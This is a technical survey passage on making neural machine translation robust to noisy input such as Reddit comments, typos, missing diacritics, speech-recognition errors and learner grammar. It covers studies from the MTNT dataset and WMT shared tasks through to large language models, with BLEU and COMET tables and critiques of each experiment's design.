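The table gives BLEU scores on MTNT for each method, before and after further fine-tuning on real MTNT pairs. The larger set, nominally 20,000 pairs, is the whole French–English training set.

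| First fine-tuning step | No MTNT pairs | 10,000 MTNT pairs | 20,000 MTNT pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.42 | 22.49 | 23.74 |
| Clean TED talks | 10.92 | not reported | 24.10 |
| Rule-made noise | 13.53 | 22.67 | 25.05 |
| Back-translation | 18.71 | 22.75 | 24.84 |
| Tagged back-translation | 20.49 | 23.89 | 25.75 |

Fine-tuning on rule-generated noise alone lowered the score by 0.89 points. The network may have learned to misspell its English output, or further training on a small corpus may have done harm by itself, as the TED result suggests. A model fine-tuned on the same 100,000 pairs without noise would have separated the two effects, but Vaibhav and colleagues do not report one.

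Tagged back-translation raised the score by 6.07 points. Vaibhav and colleagues credit the quality of the noise, since they had not fine-tuned the translation model on Reddit text. But the two models that produced the noise had trained on sentence pairs from MTNT. A developer who has those pairs can fine-tune on them directly, and fine-tuning on 10,000 of them raised the score to 22.49, two points higher than with tagged back-translation.

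The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison because every model in it trained on the real pairs. In that column, tagged back-translation added 2.01 points, rule-made noise added 1.31, and clean TED talks added 0.36. But with 10,000 real pairs, rule-made noise added only 0.18. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 0.18 and 1.31 may be partly chance.

Vaibhav and colleagues also found that the score on clean text fell roughly in proportion to the amount of rule-generated noise, and that profanity did the most harm. They suspected that the program's random placement of swear words differed too much from how people swear.

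### The 2019 shared task

In 2019 the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) held a competition on robustness, using MTNT for training and newly collected Reddit comments for testing. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports 23 submissions from 11 teams. Naver Labs Europe had the highest BLEU score in all four translation directions, and professional translators ranked its output first in every direction except English–Japanese.

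The winning team's own paper shows where the points came from. Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, give these BLEU scores on the new comments:

| System | French–English | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 25.6 | 22.1 |
| Large Transformer, filtered general data | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| With MTNT training data and tags | 45.0 | 39.0 |
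| With back-translation and inserted errors | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Four models combined | 47.9 | 41.4 |

About 70% of the improvement for French–English, and a larger share for English–French, came from a stronger general system. It used a larger network and was trained on about 36 million sentence pairs, compared with 2.2 million for the baseline.

The team spent much of its effort removing bad sentence pairs from this data. Before filtering, their French–English model translated "T'as trouvé un champion on dirait!" ("You got yourself a champion it seems!") as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!". They traced such output to misaligned sentences in a corpus gathered from the web. Removing pairs that were in the wrong language or whose two sentences differed greatly in length raised the score on the original MTNT test set from 34.4 to 39.6.

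Bérard and colleagues inserted errors that were more realistic than random letters. They collected misspellings from Reddit comments and wrote rules for common mistakes, such as "your" for "you're" and "sa" for "ça", then added the corrupted source sentences to the clean training data. Their table does not show the effect of this step separately from that of back-translation, but they state that the errors, along with special handling of emojis and capitals, had "little to no impact on BLEU scores".

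They attribute this partly to the original MTNT test set, which contains only 5 emojis and 36 words with unusual capitals, too few for BLEU to register an improvement. They suggest testing such methods on text with more of these features, such as the typo collections that Karpukhin and colleagues used.

Differences in punctuation affected BLEU scores. The French references in the new test set used typographic apostrophes and angle quotation marks, while the training data mostly used plain ones. Changing the marks in the finished translations to match the references raised the English–French score by about 5 points, more than adding the MTNT training data did.

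Other entries also provide little evidence that inserting errors helps. The team that came second in BLEU for both French directions used back-translation and fine-tuning on MTNT, without inserted errors, and finished about 3 points behind Naver. A team that dropped and doubled letters came last in Japanese–English with 6.42 BLEU, compared with 5.8 for the baseline. Its result is weak evidence about source-side noise because it also corrupted the target sentences and its systems for other directions were weak too.

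### Noise on the target side

Li and Specia (2019), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation*, used the same data to study the effect of noise in the target sentences. Their French–English Transformer scored 34.41 BLEU on MTNT after training on clean text and 40.16 after fine-tuning on MTNT's French–English pairs.

They then added pairs made by back-translating English Reddit comments, and the score fell to 37.93. In these pairs the target sentence is a real, noisy comment, while the source sentence is machine-made French and therefore fairly clean. A noise-tolerant model needs to learn the reverse, translating noisy source sentences into clean target sentences. Adding MTNT's English–French pairs in reverse caused a similar problem and gave a score of 38.25.

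As an alternative, Li and Specia translated French comments into English with a fine-tuned model and used the output as target sentences. This "forward translation" keeps the noise in the source sentences. They also created about 7,000 pairs by matching comments with similar wording and swapping their translations. With both additions and a second round of fine-tuning on the French–English pairs, the score reached 40.57, only 0.41 points above simple fine-tuning on the real pairs.

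Back-translation worked better for the other teams, probably because they handled its output differently. Vaibhav and colleagues translated French into English and back, so their target sentences were still the original English ones. Bérard and colleagues tagged each back-translated source sentence and found that this improved scores.

### The 2020 shared task

The second competition tested systems on kinds of text for which they had no special training data. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three test sources: comments by Wikipedia editors, many of them abusive; Reddit comments; and sentences from a speech collection. Only two teams worked specifically on robustness. Both added synthetic noise to their training data but saw no improvement on the new kinds of text.

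Human judges rated the technology company OPPO's translations of the Reddit comments highest on average in both English–Japanese and Japanese–English. OPPO had done no special work on robustness. A few thousand MTNT pairs, supplied in a second phase, raised Naver's scores by about 2 BLEU points in each direction.

Naver's synthetic noise worked very well against typos. In *Naver Labs Europe's Participation in the Robustness, Chat, and Biomedical Tasks*, Bérard, Nikoulina and colleagues (2020) corrupted one source sentence in ten. Each character in those sentences had a 10% chance of an edit, so about 47% of their six-letter words received at least one error. The edits were deletions, insertions, substitutions, swaps and doubled letters, and the program drew new ones on every pass. A tag marked the corrupted sentences for the model.

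They tested the English–German model on news text in which they had edited a tenth of the characters. Noise training raised the score on this text from 10.8 to 29.3 BLEU, while the score on clean text went from 42.0 to 42.4. It also raised the score from 14.3 to 31.2 on test sentences with every letter e removed, a kind of damage the model had not trained on. The test errors were synthetic and mostly of the same kinds as the training errors, so the gain on human typos would probably be smaller. A model can also become far more tolerant of damaged spelling without improving on unfamiliar kinds of text.

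### Noisy references and an attempt to clean them

MTNT is a flawed test of noisy input because its reference translations are noisy too. *Ask Language Model to Clean Your Noisy Translation Data* (Bolding, Liao and colleagues, 2023) quotes a French comment that begins with a long "REEEE", which the translator copied into the English. A system that leaves out the "REEEE", or writes standard English where the translator wrote slang, loses BLEU points.

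Bolding and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to clean the target sentences. They gave it both the source and target sentences, only the target, or only the source, which it translated again. If an automatic similarity measure showed that the result differed too much in meaning from the original, they repeated the request up to ten times. Four of the paper's authors compared 100 French–English examples and preferred the version made from both sentences. In the French targets, this method reduced spelling and grammar errors from 7.13 to 0.55 per 100 tokens and slang from 2.23 to 0.69. Cleaning had little effect on the Japanese targets.

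They then trained subword Transformers on clean text plus a copy with letter errors in about 10% of the source tokens. The BLEU scores differ from the null result of 2019:

| Test set | French–English, clean training | French–English, noise training | English–French, clean training | English–French, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 29.2 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| MTNT | 23.1 | 25.0 | 20.1 | 22.4 |
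| MTNT, cleaned references | 25.3 | 28.3 | 19.7 | 22.1 |

Noise training added about 2 points on the original MTNT in both directions. For English–French, it added even more on ordinary news, so the gain in that direction can't come mainly from tolerance of noise. The corrupted copy doubled the training set, and all models trained for 20 passes, so the noise-trained models took twice as many steps. A control trained on clean text for the same number of steps would show how much the extra training mattered.

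Noise training did better on French–English, with gains of 0.7 points on news, 1.9 on MTNT and 3.0 with the cleaned references. Some of this benefit is probably specific to noisy input, and the original, noisy references may have hidden part of it. Karpukhin and colleagues may have seen less improvement because they corrupted 40% of the tokens and kept no separate clean copy. Surprisingly, random letter errors also did better than errors collected from MTNT itself. The MTNT errors raised the French–English score on the original references only to 23.6.

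Bolding and colleagues take the larger gains as evidence that the cleaned references make a better test. This assumes that noise training helps on Reddit comments, which is what the test should establish. Scores may also have risen because GPT-3.5 brought the references closer to the typical wording of machine translation.

### A noise problem or a domain problem

In machine translation, a domain is a kind of text with its own topics, vocabulary and style, such as news or medical reports. Michel and Neubig argued that noisy text is more than just another domain, because misspellings and inconsistent grammar give the same word or phrase many forms. They pointed out that their models still made serious mistakes after fine-tuning on MTNT, although scores had risen by 7 to 8 points for English and French.

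One of their examples supports the opposite view. The comment "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?" means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?", but the fine-tuned model translated it as "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?". The French has no misspellings. It is difficult because it uses an idiom ("faire la gueule", "to sulk") and a colloquial word order, and a model cannot learn either from sentences with corrupted letters.

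Li and Specia separate style from noise more directly in their experiments with recorded talks. They fine-tuned their English–French model either on human transcripts of the talks or on a speech recogniser's transcripts of the same talks, with the same human translations as targets. The human transcripts contain informal spoken language but few errors, while the recogniser got about 32% of the words wrong. On MTNT, the model scored 30.12 without fine-tuning, 34.15 with the human transcripts and 31.09 with the recogniser's. Fine-tuning on MTNT itself gave 36.15. Clean informal language from the talks therefore produced two thirds of the gain from real Reddit data, and the recogniser's errors removed most of that gain.

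The comparison is limited because a recogniser makes different errors from a typist, and this one often skipped whole phrases. For French–English, transcripts from a similar collection of talks did not help on the original MTNT test set, but they added 2.14 points on the 2019 test set.

The results suggest that Reddit comments are hard to translate mainly because their domain differs from that of the usual training data. Training on text from Reddit or other informal sources consistently helped more than inserting errors did. Broader training also seems to help, since GPT-3.5 ranked above a translation model fine-tuned on MTNT in a comparison by Peters and Martins.

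Other user-written text may contain more errors. In the Czech sentences that Náplava and colleagues took from a translation service, errors alone lowered an ordinary system's score by 7.6 points. Measuring such a drop requires corrected source sentences, and Peters and Martins noted in 2024 that MTNT has none.

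## 2020 to 2023: errors modelled on particular sources

Random letter edits don't reproduce the patterns in real errors. Speech recognisers confuse words that sound alike, learners of English leave out articles, and people writing informal Latvian may omit the marks on letters such as "ū" and "ļ". Several groups therefore built generators that each imitated one source of error. Models trained on a generator's output usually did very well on further output from the same generator. Fewer groups tested on independently collected errors, where the gains were about one to three BLEU points for speech recognition and about one point for learners' English.

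### Typos and missing diacritics in three Baltic countries

Bergmanis, Stafanovičs and Pinnis (2020), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation*, wrote ten rules for corrupting Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian. They illustrate them with the Latvian sentence "Balta jūra, zaļa zeme." ("White sea, green land."):

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a letter | Balzta jūra, zaļa zeme. |
| Delete a letter | alta jūra, zaļa zeme. |
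| Swap letters | Batla jūra, zaļa zeme. |
| Hit a neighbouring key | Balta jūra, xaļa zeme. |
| Add a diacritic | Balta jūra, zaļa zēme. |
| Substitute a similar real word | Balta jūra, zaļa zemi. |
| Remove punctuation | Balta jūra zaļa zeme |
| Add a comma | Balta, jūra, zaļa zeme. |
| Remove all diacritics | Balta jura, zala zeme. |
| Spell out all diacritics | Balta juura, zalja zeme. |

The bottom two rules imitate a deliberate way of writing and apply to the whole sentence. Bergmanis and colleagues do not state how many words the program corrupts under the other rules.

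They first tested each rule separately on Latvian–English. Each system trained on 4.5 million clean sentence pairs plus a copy of the same size that one rule had corrupted. These are some of the BLEU scores on development data:

| Training | Clean | No diacritics | Swapped letters | Deleted letters | No punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 21.4 | 9.3 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 16.9 |
| With diacritics removed | 21.9 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 20.5 | 17.1 |
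| With swapped letters | 22.0 | 12.1 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 17.4 |
| With deleted letters | 21.8 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| With neighbouring keys | 21.7 | 12.8 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| With punctuation removed | 21.6 | 9.5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 20.4 |

A specific rule clearly helped with missing diacritics. Removing them lowered the ordinary system's score by 12.1 points. Training on text without diacritics recovered 11.9 of these points, while the best letter rule, neighbouring keys, recovered only 3.5. The pattern was the same for missing punctuation, but the differences were smaller.

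The choice among letter rules mattered much less. The system trained on swapped letters scored slightly higher on deleted letters than the one trained on deletions. In Karpukhin and colleagues' 2019 experiment, deletions had been the most useful edit and swaps the least, but that test used human typos at a much higher rate. Bergmanis and colleagues dropped the rules for added letters, deleted letters and extra commas as redundant.

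They then trained large systems on 22 million Lithuanian, 35 million Estonian and 45 million Latvian sentence pairs. The noise-trained versions also received a corrupted copy of the whole corpus, with the remaining kinds of error in equal shares. On average, the ordinary systems scored 2 to 3 BLEU points lower on corrupted text than on clean text. The noise-trained systems lost only about 0.4 points, and they scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than the ordinary systems on clean text.

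In Latvian, diacritic errors lowered the scores most. The ordinary system scored 19.0 on clean text, 10.8 on text without diacritics and 8.2 on text with diacritics spelled out, but between 17.6 and 18.2 on the other five kinds of error. After noise training, its scores on all seven kinds of error were between 18.6 and 19.2.

All the test errors came from the same rules as the training errors. This matters little for missing diacritics, because stripping them by program gives the same text as a person leaving them out. For typos, the near-clean scores may not hold for mistakes people make.

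### Measuring how much the translation changes

A single typo can change a translation a great deal. When Bergmanis and colleagues swapped two letters in "lietotāji" ("users"), "Twitter users" became "Twitter's lieutenants" after one swap and "The Twitter countryside" after another. To measure such changes without human translations, they corrupted each sentence ten times and compared the results with the system's own translation of the clean sentence:

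$$\text{10NT-TER} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \text{TER}\big(M(x'_k),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the system's translation of the clean sentence $x$, and $x'_1, \dots, x'_{10}$ are the corrupted versions. Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of word edits needed to turn one translation into the other, divided by the number of words. A score of 0 means that the errors did not change the translation.

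Noise training lowered the Latvian score from 0.29 to 0.11. For swapped letters alone, the score fell from 0.17 to 0.09, or from about one edit in six words to one in eleven. The averages for the other two languages fell from 0.19 to 0.08 and from 0.25 to 0.13.

*Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* separates the loss of quality from the change in output. With $y$ as the human translation, it defines

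$$\text{ROBUST} = \frac{\text{BLEU}(M(x'),\, y)}{\text{BLEU}(M(x),\, y)}, \qquad \text{CONSIS} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the BLEU score of $M(x')$ with $M(x)$ as the reference, and $b$ is the score with the two exchanged. ROBUST is thus the share of quality that survives the errors, and CONSIS is the similarity of the two outputs.

CONSIS needs no human translation, so a developer can use it on any text. In the paper's experiments, its correlation with ROBUST was 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair. The two can still differ, because a model may translate a corrupted sentence correctly in different words, which lowers consistency but not quality, or give the same wrong translation for the clean and corrupted sentences, which counts as perfectly consistent.

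### Errors learned from a speech recogniser

Many speech translation systems run a speech recogniser and then translate its transcript. In 2017, Sperber and colleagues trained a translation model on random word errors and found that more realistic errors brought no noticeable improvement. Martucci, Cettolo and colleagues (2021) did find an improvement in *Lexical Modeling of ASR Errors for Robust Speech Translation*, where they learned the errors word by word from a recogniser's output.

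Their program aligns automatic transcripts with human ones and counts what the recogniser wrote for each spoken word. The counts become probabilities:

$$\Pr(a \mid c) = \frac{N(c, a)}{\sum_{a'} N(c, a')}$$

where $N(c,a)$ is the number of times the recogniser wrote $a$ for the correct word $c$. If it wrote "their" for "there" in 6 of 100 cases, the program makes this replacement 6% of the time. It learns rates for deleted and inserted words in the same way.

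Martucci and colleagues fine-tuned a large translation model on speeches from the European Parliament. They compared the learned errors with random word errors made by Sperber and colleagues' method, and with the recogniser's actual transcripts. The test input was the recogniser's output for other speeches, which differed from the human transcripts in about 30% of tokens. The scores are in BLEU:

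| Source side of the fine-tuning data | English–Italian | German–English | French–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts only | 25.21 | 27.87 | 33.78 |
| With random word errors | 25.44 | 28.41 | 34.35 |
| With learned errors | 26.05 | 28.88 | 34.91 |
| With the recogniser's transcripts | 26.09 | 29.32 | 35.18 |

The learned errors added 0.8 to 1.1 points, about two to four times as much as random errors and nearly as much as real transcripts. The model lost at most 0.4 points on human transcripts. Part of the advantage over random errors may come from errors in capitals and punctuation, which make up about 30% of the recogniser's errors and which random word replacement rarely reproduces.

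They also tested whether the learned errors work for another recogniser and another subject. They fitted the generator to the parliamentary speeches, used it to corrupt news text for fine-tuning, and tested on an hour of news audio. With the original recogniser, the best scores were 27.04 for learned errors and 25.90 for random ones, compared with 24.71 before fine-tuning. With a recogniser of a different design, the corresponding scores were 21.86, 20.57 and 18.67. The test set has only 196 segments, but learned errors did better than random ones with both recognisers at every amount of training data.

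The generator needed only two hours of transcribed speech to outperform random errors, and it reached its best performance with about 10,000 segments. *Robustness of Multi-Source MT to Transcription Errors* (2023) reused the generator to simulate errors in its study of translation from two source languages at once.

Other groups tried different ways of making the errors more realistic. Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *An Approach to Improve Robustness of NLP Systems against ASR Errors*, used a pretrained language model to generate them. *Inverted Projection for Robust Speech Translation* (2021) trained a model on a recogniser's word errors and the misplaced sentence breaks of automatic punctuation. This model scored more than one BLEU point higher than one trained on human transcripts, both on a standard test collection and on YouTube videos.

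Speech recognition errors still reduced translation quality in 2025. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) reports 32.9 BLEU for translations of the recogniser's top-ranked transcript and 36.0 for translations of the best transcript among its candidates. Training on corrupted text has also spread to systems that translate speech without a transcript. In *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used adversarial text to train such systems and improved their robustness by an average of more than 3 BLEU points across four language pairs.

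### Chinese words that sound alike

People often type Chinese by entering the pronunciation in Latin letters and choosing from a list of characters, so a typical error is a wrong character with the right sound. In an example from *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Joint Textual and Phonetic Embedding* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), replacing "yǒu" ("have") with "yòu" ("again") in a news sentence about 109 deaths made an ordinary Transformer produce the phrase "the hpv has been found dead".

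Their generator replaces random words with others of similar pronunciation. They added 800,000 pairs with such errors to a clean corpus of two million. They also changed the network so that it receives the sound of each word $w$ as well as its written form:

$$v(w) = (1-\beta)\, e(w) + \beta\, s(w)$$

Here $e(w)$ is the usual word vector, $s(w)$ is the average of the vectors for the word's syllables, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to sound. The best value was 0.95. At $\beta = 1$, errors of this kind hardly affect the model, but it can no longer distinguish words that sound the same, and it translates clean text less well.

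For the test, they gave each word that had a sound-alike a 10% or 20% chance of replacement. The table shows BLEU scores for Chinese–English:

| Model | Clean | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.97 | 41.33 | 37.11 |
| Ordinary, noise training | 43.94 | 42.61 | 41.33 |
| With sound | 48.91 | 45.71 | 42.66 |
| With sound, noise training | 48.06 | 47.37 | 46.47 |

Noise training added 4.22 points at the higher rate but lowered the ordinary model's score on clean text by 2.03. Supplying pronunciations helped more than noise training and also improved clean translation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clean-text gain comes from a form of regularisation. Combining the two methods worked best on noisy text.

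The experiment included no comparison with random word replacement, so it can't show how much the choice of similar-sounding words contributed. It also can't show how well the model would translate text with real typing errors, because the test errors came from the same procedure as the training errors.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Homophone Noise for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea more selectively, using a detector to find words that may be homophone errors and replacing only those with their syllables before translation. They also reported improvements on both noisy and clean text.

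### Learners' grammar

In *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2018) imitated the grammar mistakes of people learning English. They counted the corrections in a collection of student essays from Singapore to find how often writers made each kind of mistake, such as dropping an article or using one preposition for another. Their program parses a correct sentence, finds the places where such a mistake could occur, and inserts one according to these frequencies. Each corrupted sentence contains a single error, such as "226 vote" for "226 votes".

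As a simpler comparison, they deleted one random letter per sentence. Most models trained on two million English–Spanish pairs plus a corrupted copy, while the model for all kinds of error received one copy for each of the four grammar errors and one for deleted letters. The BLEU scores on corrupted news text were:

| Training | Clean | Articles | Prepositions | Noun number | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
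| Clean text only | 33.0 | 31.3 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| With deleted letters | 32.9 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 29.5 | 32.0 |
| With the error tested | 32.5–32.7 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| With all kinds | 32.7 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 30.6 | 32.0 |

Training on sentences with deleted letters did not improve the translation of sentences with grammar errors. Training on the same type of grammar error clearly helped only with noun number, where it added 1.7 points. The gain was 0.4 points or less for articles and prepositions, and there was none for verb agreement.

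To test on real mistakes, the group also had professionals translate 1,501 sentences by learners of English into Spanish. On the development half, training on all kinds of error raised the score from 31.1 to 32.2. On the test half, the paper reports a rise from 26.2 to 26.8 in its table but from 24.2 to 25.6 in its text. According to the table, running an automatic grammar corrector on the sentences before translation helped the ordinary model slightly more, raising its score to 27.0. The group did not use these sentences to test the model trained on deleted letters, so it is uncertain whether the gain required imitating learners' grammar.

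Anastasopoulos (2019), in *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, examined how a leading English–German system handled real mistakes in about 218,500 sentences, mostly by learners. He compared the size of the change in the translation with the size of the change in the source:

$$\text{NR} = \frac{100 - \text{BLEU}(M(x'),\, M(x))}{100 - \text{BLEU}(x',\, x)}$$

Here $x'$ is the learner's sentence and $x$ the corrected one. A value above 1 means the translation changed more than the source did. The average was 2.55. The translation stayed exactly the same for about 32% of sentences with one error, 13% of those with two, and 6% of those with three. These figures overstate the harm because they include harmless changes, such as a switch between two German words for "want".

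The system handled wrong verb endings, word order and capitals best, and wrongly chosen nouns, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions worst. A wrong ending usually leaves the meaning clear, but a wrong word may form a correct sentence with a different meaning. To override such words, a model would have to learn not to rely on what the writer wrote. Anastasopoulos suggests that the system's tolerance came partly from back-translation, since millions of its source sentences were imperfect machine output. If so, back-translation had already served as a kind of unintended noise training.

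### Asking the model to correct the errors as well

Passban and colleagues, whose training and test errors came from the same lists of human misspellings, also tried to improve on plain noise training. They tested three additions, all of which apply only during training:

- The target sentence ends with the correct spelling of the corrupted source word, so the model learns to translate and then correct.
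- A second output layer in the decoder produces the correct spellings separately.
- A fixed copy of the encoder reads the clean sentence, and the main encoder has to produce a similar representation from the corrupted one.

The encoder version adds a penalty to the translation loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.75\, L + 0.25\, \lVert r(x') - r(x) \rVert^2$$

up to a constant factor in the penalty, where $r(x')$ and $r(x)$ are the two encoders' summaries of the whole sentence. A single summary is necessary because a typo can change the number of subwords, which would leave the encoders with lists of different lengths.

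The additions made little difference. With errors in 30% of the words, the English–German subword model scored 11.89 BLEU without noise training and 21.84 with it. The three additions gave 21.16, 21.47 and 22.63 in the order listed. For German–English, all four noise-trained models scored between 27.50 and 27.65.

Passban and colleagues write that their models suffer no deterioration with errors in up to 10% of the words. This holds for the German–English subword models, which scored at least 28.2 on such text, compared with 28.04 for the ordinary model on clean text. For English–German, the best subword model scored 27.68 on text with errors, below the ordinary model's 28.46 on clean text.

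### Varying the subword split instead of the spelling

Subword regularisation, which Kudo introduced in 2018, prepares a model for the unfamiliar pieces that typos produce by splitting correctly spelled words in different ways during training. For the source side, the objective resembles that of noise training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid x)} \; L(\theta, s, y)$$

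The average is now over possible splits $s$ of the sentence, and the letters stay the same. Kudo's method draws the splits from a separate subword language model. BPE-dropout, from Provilkov and colleagues, skips some of the usual merges at random and needs no such model.

Provilkov and colleagues found that the learned vectors nearest to a rare subword's vector often belonged to unrelated rare subwords with ordinary splitting, but more often to subwords that shared letters with it when the splitting varied. This could help a model connect the fragments of a misspelled word with the original. Varied splitting made training sentences about 1.25 times longer in subwords but barely changed translation speed. With 16 million English–French pairs, varying the splitting only on the source side raised the score on clean text from 34.37 to 34.82, while varying it on both sides lowered the score to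 33.66.

Park, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, made a white-box version that uses gradients to choose the splits that most increase the loss. They trained on about 232,000 French–English pairs from talks and tested on words with deleted, inserted or replaced letters:

| Training | Clean | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
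|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary splits | 37.9 | 30.7 | 20.3 | 11.4 |
| Kudo's random splits | 38.1 | 33.2 | 23.3 | 14.7 |
| Splits chosen by gradient | 38.5 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 21.8 |

None of these models was trained on typos, yet the chosen splits nearly doubled the score at the highest noise rate. Choosing by gradient made a large difference here, unlike in most of the experiments that replaced words.

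No experiment in this group trained one model on varied splits and another on letter noise with the same data, so the two methods can only be compared roughly. At the 10% rate, random splits reduced the loss from typos by about a third and chosen splits by about half. In Bergmanis and colleagues' Latvian experiment, training on swapped letters reduced the loss from swapped letters from 1.9 points to 0.3. Letter noise had the advantage of matching the test errors, whereas training on varied splits doesn't require guessing which errors will occur.

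The results on independently collected text are mixed. On the 2019 Reddit test set, Park and colleagues raised the French–English score from 27.6 to 30.2, and Kudo's random splits alone reached 29.3. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations* used about a hundred times as much French–English data and found no consistent benefit. BPE-dropout clearly helped on synthetic typos, but it left the score on the same Reddit set unchanged at 45.84 and raised the score on French restaurant reviews from 30.96 to 31.28, well within the margin of error. The paper suggests that a large corpus may already contain the common misspellings.

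### Made-up words

In *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations*, Xu, Aw and colleagues (2021) argued that a developer cannot foresee all the errors and new words in real text. They replaced a random tenth of the source words with tokens from a list of 10,000 made-up words, which imitate no particular error. An added layer in the encoder learned to restore the representation of the clean sentence.

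They tested on text from real users, including 2,000 Chinese social media sentences collected for the purpose. When they changed only the encoder, the score on these sentences rose 1.4 points, from 22.41 to 23.81, while the average score on Chinese news rose 0.38 points. In French, the gains were 0.7 to 0.9 points on Reddit comments and 0.7 on news, so most of the French improvement was probably not specific to noisy text.

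Xu and colleagues also compared made-up words with other replacements made at the same rate. Random real words, words with similar meanings and small random changes to the vectors each brought about half the improvement that made-up words did. They suspect that a real word in the wrong place damages what the model has learned about that word, which a made-up word cannot do.

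## 2024 to 2026: large models that tolerate typos without special training

Nearly all the models described so far learned to translate a single language pair from scratch, and typos made their translations much worse. By 2024 much translation had moved to large pretrained models. Training such a model on errors costs more than training a small one, and a developer cannot add a special network design to a finished system. Peters and Martins therefore tested whether large models need either measure. They found that these models tolerate typos far better than small translation models, even when both translate clean text about equally well. The final version of their paper, presented at a conference in July 2025, reached the same conclusion.

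### Four kinds of typo

The first version, from March 2024, used sentences from FLORES-200, a standard test collection, and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the source words. A program swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter, doubled one, or replaced one with its neighbour on the keyboard, and each test set contained only one type of error. The program used the usual keyboard layout for each language, and it split Korean syllable blocks into single keystrokes before adding errors, because that is how people type them.

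They compared four kinds of model:

| Name | Description | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | Transformers trained from scratch on one language pair | 74 to 235 million |
| NLLB | One translation model for 202 languages | 3.3 billion |
| Tower | A language model based on Llama 2, trained to follow translation instructions in 10 languages | 7 billion |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's general language model | undisclosed |

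None of the three open systems used a technique designed for robustness. All four systems are old by the standards of late 2026. NLLB dates from 2022, and the version of GPT-3.5 dates from November 2023.

To express robustness as one number, Peters and Martins measured how far each model's COMET score fell as the noise rate rose. Let $d(p)$ be the score with a share $p$ of the words corrupted, minus the score on clean text. They fitted a straight line through zero, which by least squares has the slope

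$$b = \frac{\sum_p p\, d(p)}{\sum_p p^2}$$

They call $b$ the COMET-slope. It estimates how many points a model would lose if every word contained an error, with COMET on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for English–French:

| Model | Clean score | Swapped letters | Deleted letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
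| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

The models' scores on clean text are within 1.1 points of each other, but swapped letters lower OPUS's score 16 times as fast as GPT-3.5's. According to the fitted lines, swapping letters in a fifth of the words lowers the score by 14.2 points for OPUS, 4.4 for NLLB, 3.7 for Tower and 0.9 for GPT-3.5.

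Peters and Martins tested four kinds of error in eight translation directions, between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese. OPUS had the steepest loss in all 32 comparisons, and GPT-3.5 had the smallest in 31. The exception was doubled letters in Korean–English, where NLLB had a slightly smaller loss.

Doubled letters did little harm to the large models, probably because all the original letters remain in order. Hitting a neighbouring key, which removes the correct letter and adds a misleading one, was usually the most harmful error.

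A straight line fits the losses of OPUS only roughly. When Peters and Martins ran a spelling corrector before translation, the English–French OPUS model gained more than 40 points on text with errors in at least half of the words. But the slopes in the table imply a loss of at most 37 points at a noise rate of 50%, and a corrector can hardly recover more points than the model lost to the errors. The score apparently falls fast at first and then levels off. If so, the slope overstates the damage to OPUS at very high noise rates and understates it at the low rates found in most real text.

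With a slope of −71, OPUS would also score about 17 when every word contains an error. Zouhar and colleagues got a higher score, 33.5 on the same scale, for an English–German file of empty lines. The test sets differ, but the comparison is another reason to use the slopes to rank models rather than predict particular scores.

Peters and Martins also measured the fluency of the translations by how well another language model, GPT-2, could predict them. When letters in the French source were swapped, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the noise rate rose. GPT-3.5's translations also stayed close to their original quality. NLLB's slope was −20.75 from French to English, so many of its sentences must have been fluent but wrong, with nothing to alert a reader who doesn't know French.

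### Korean and Chinese

GPT-3.5's tolerance depended heavily on the source language. For swapped letters, its slope was between −3.76 and −6.78 in every direction except Korean–English, where it was −20.89. The slope for English–Korean was only −4.79, so producing Korean was not the difficulty.

Chinese source sentences also caused trouble. *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023) replaced characters in Chinese news sentences and had GPT-3.5 translate them into English, either with a bare instruction or with a few worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the loss in BLEU points:

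| Noise rate | Bare instruction | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 2.42 | 2.79 |
| 15% | 5.29 | 5.35 |

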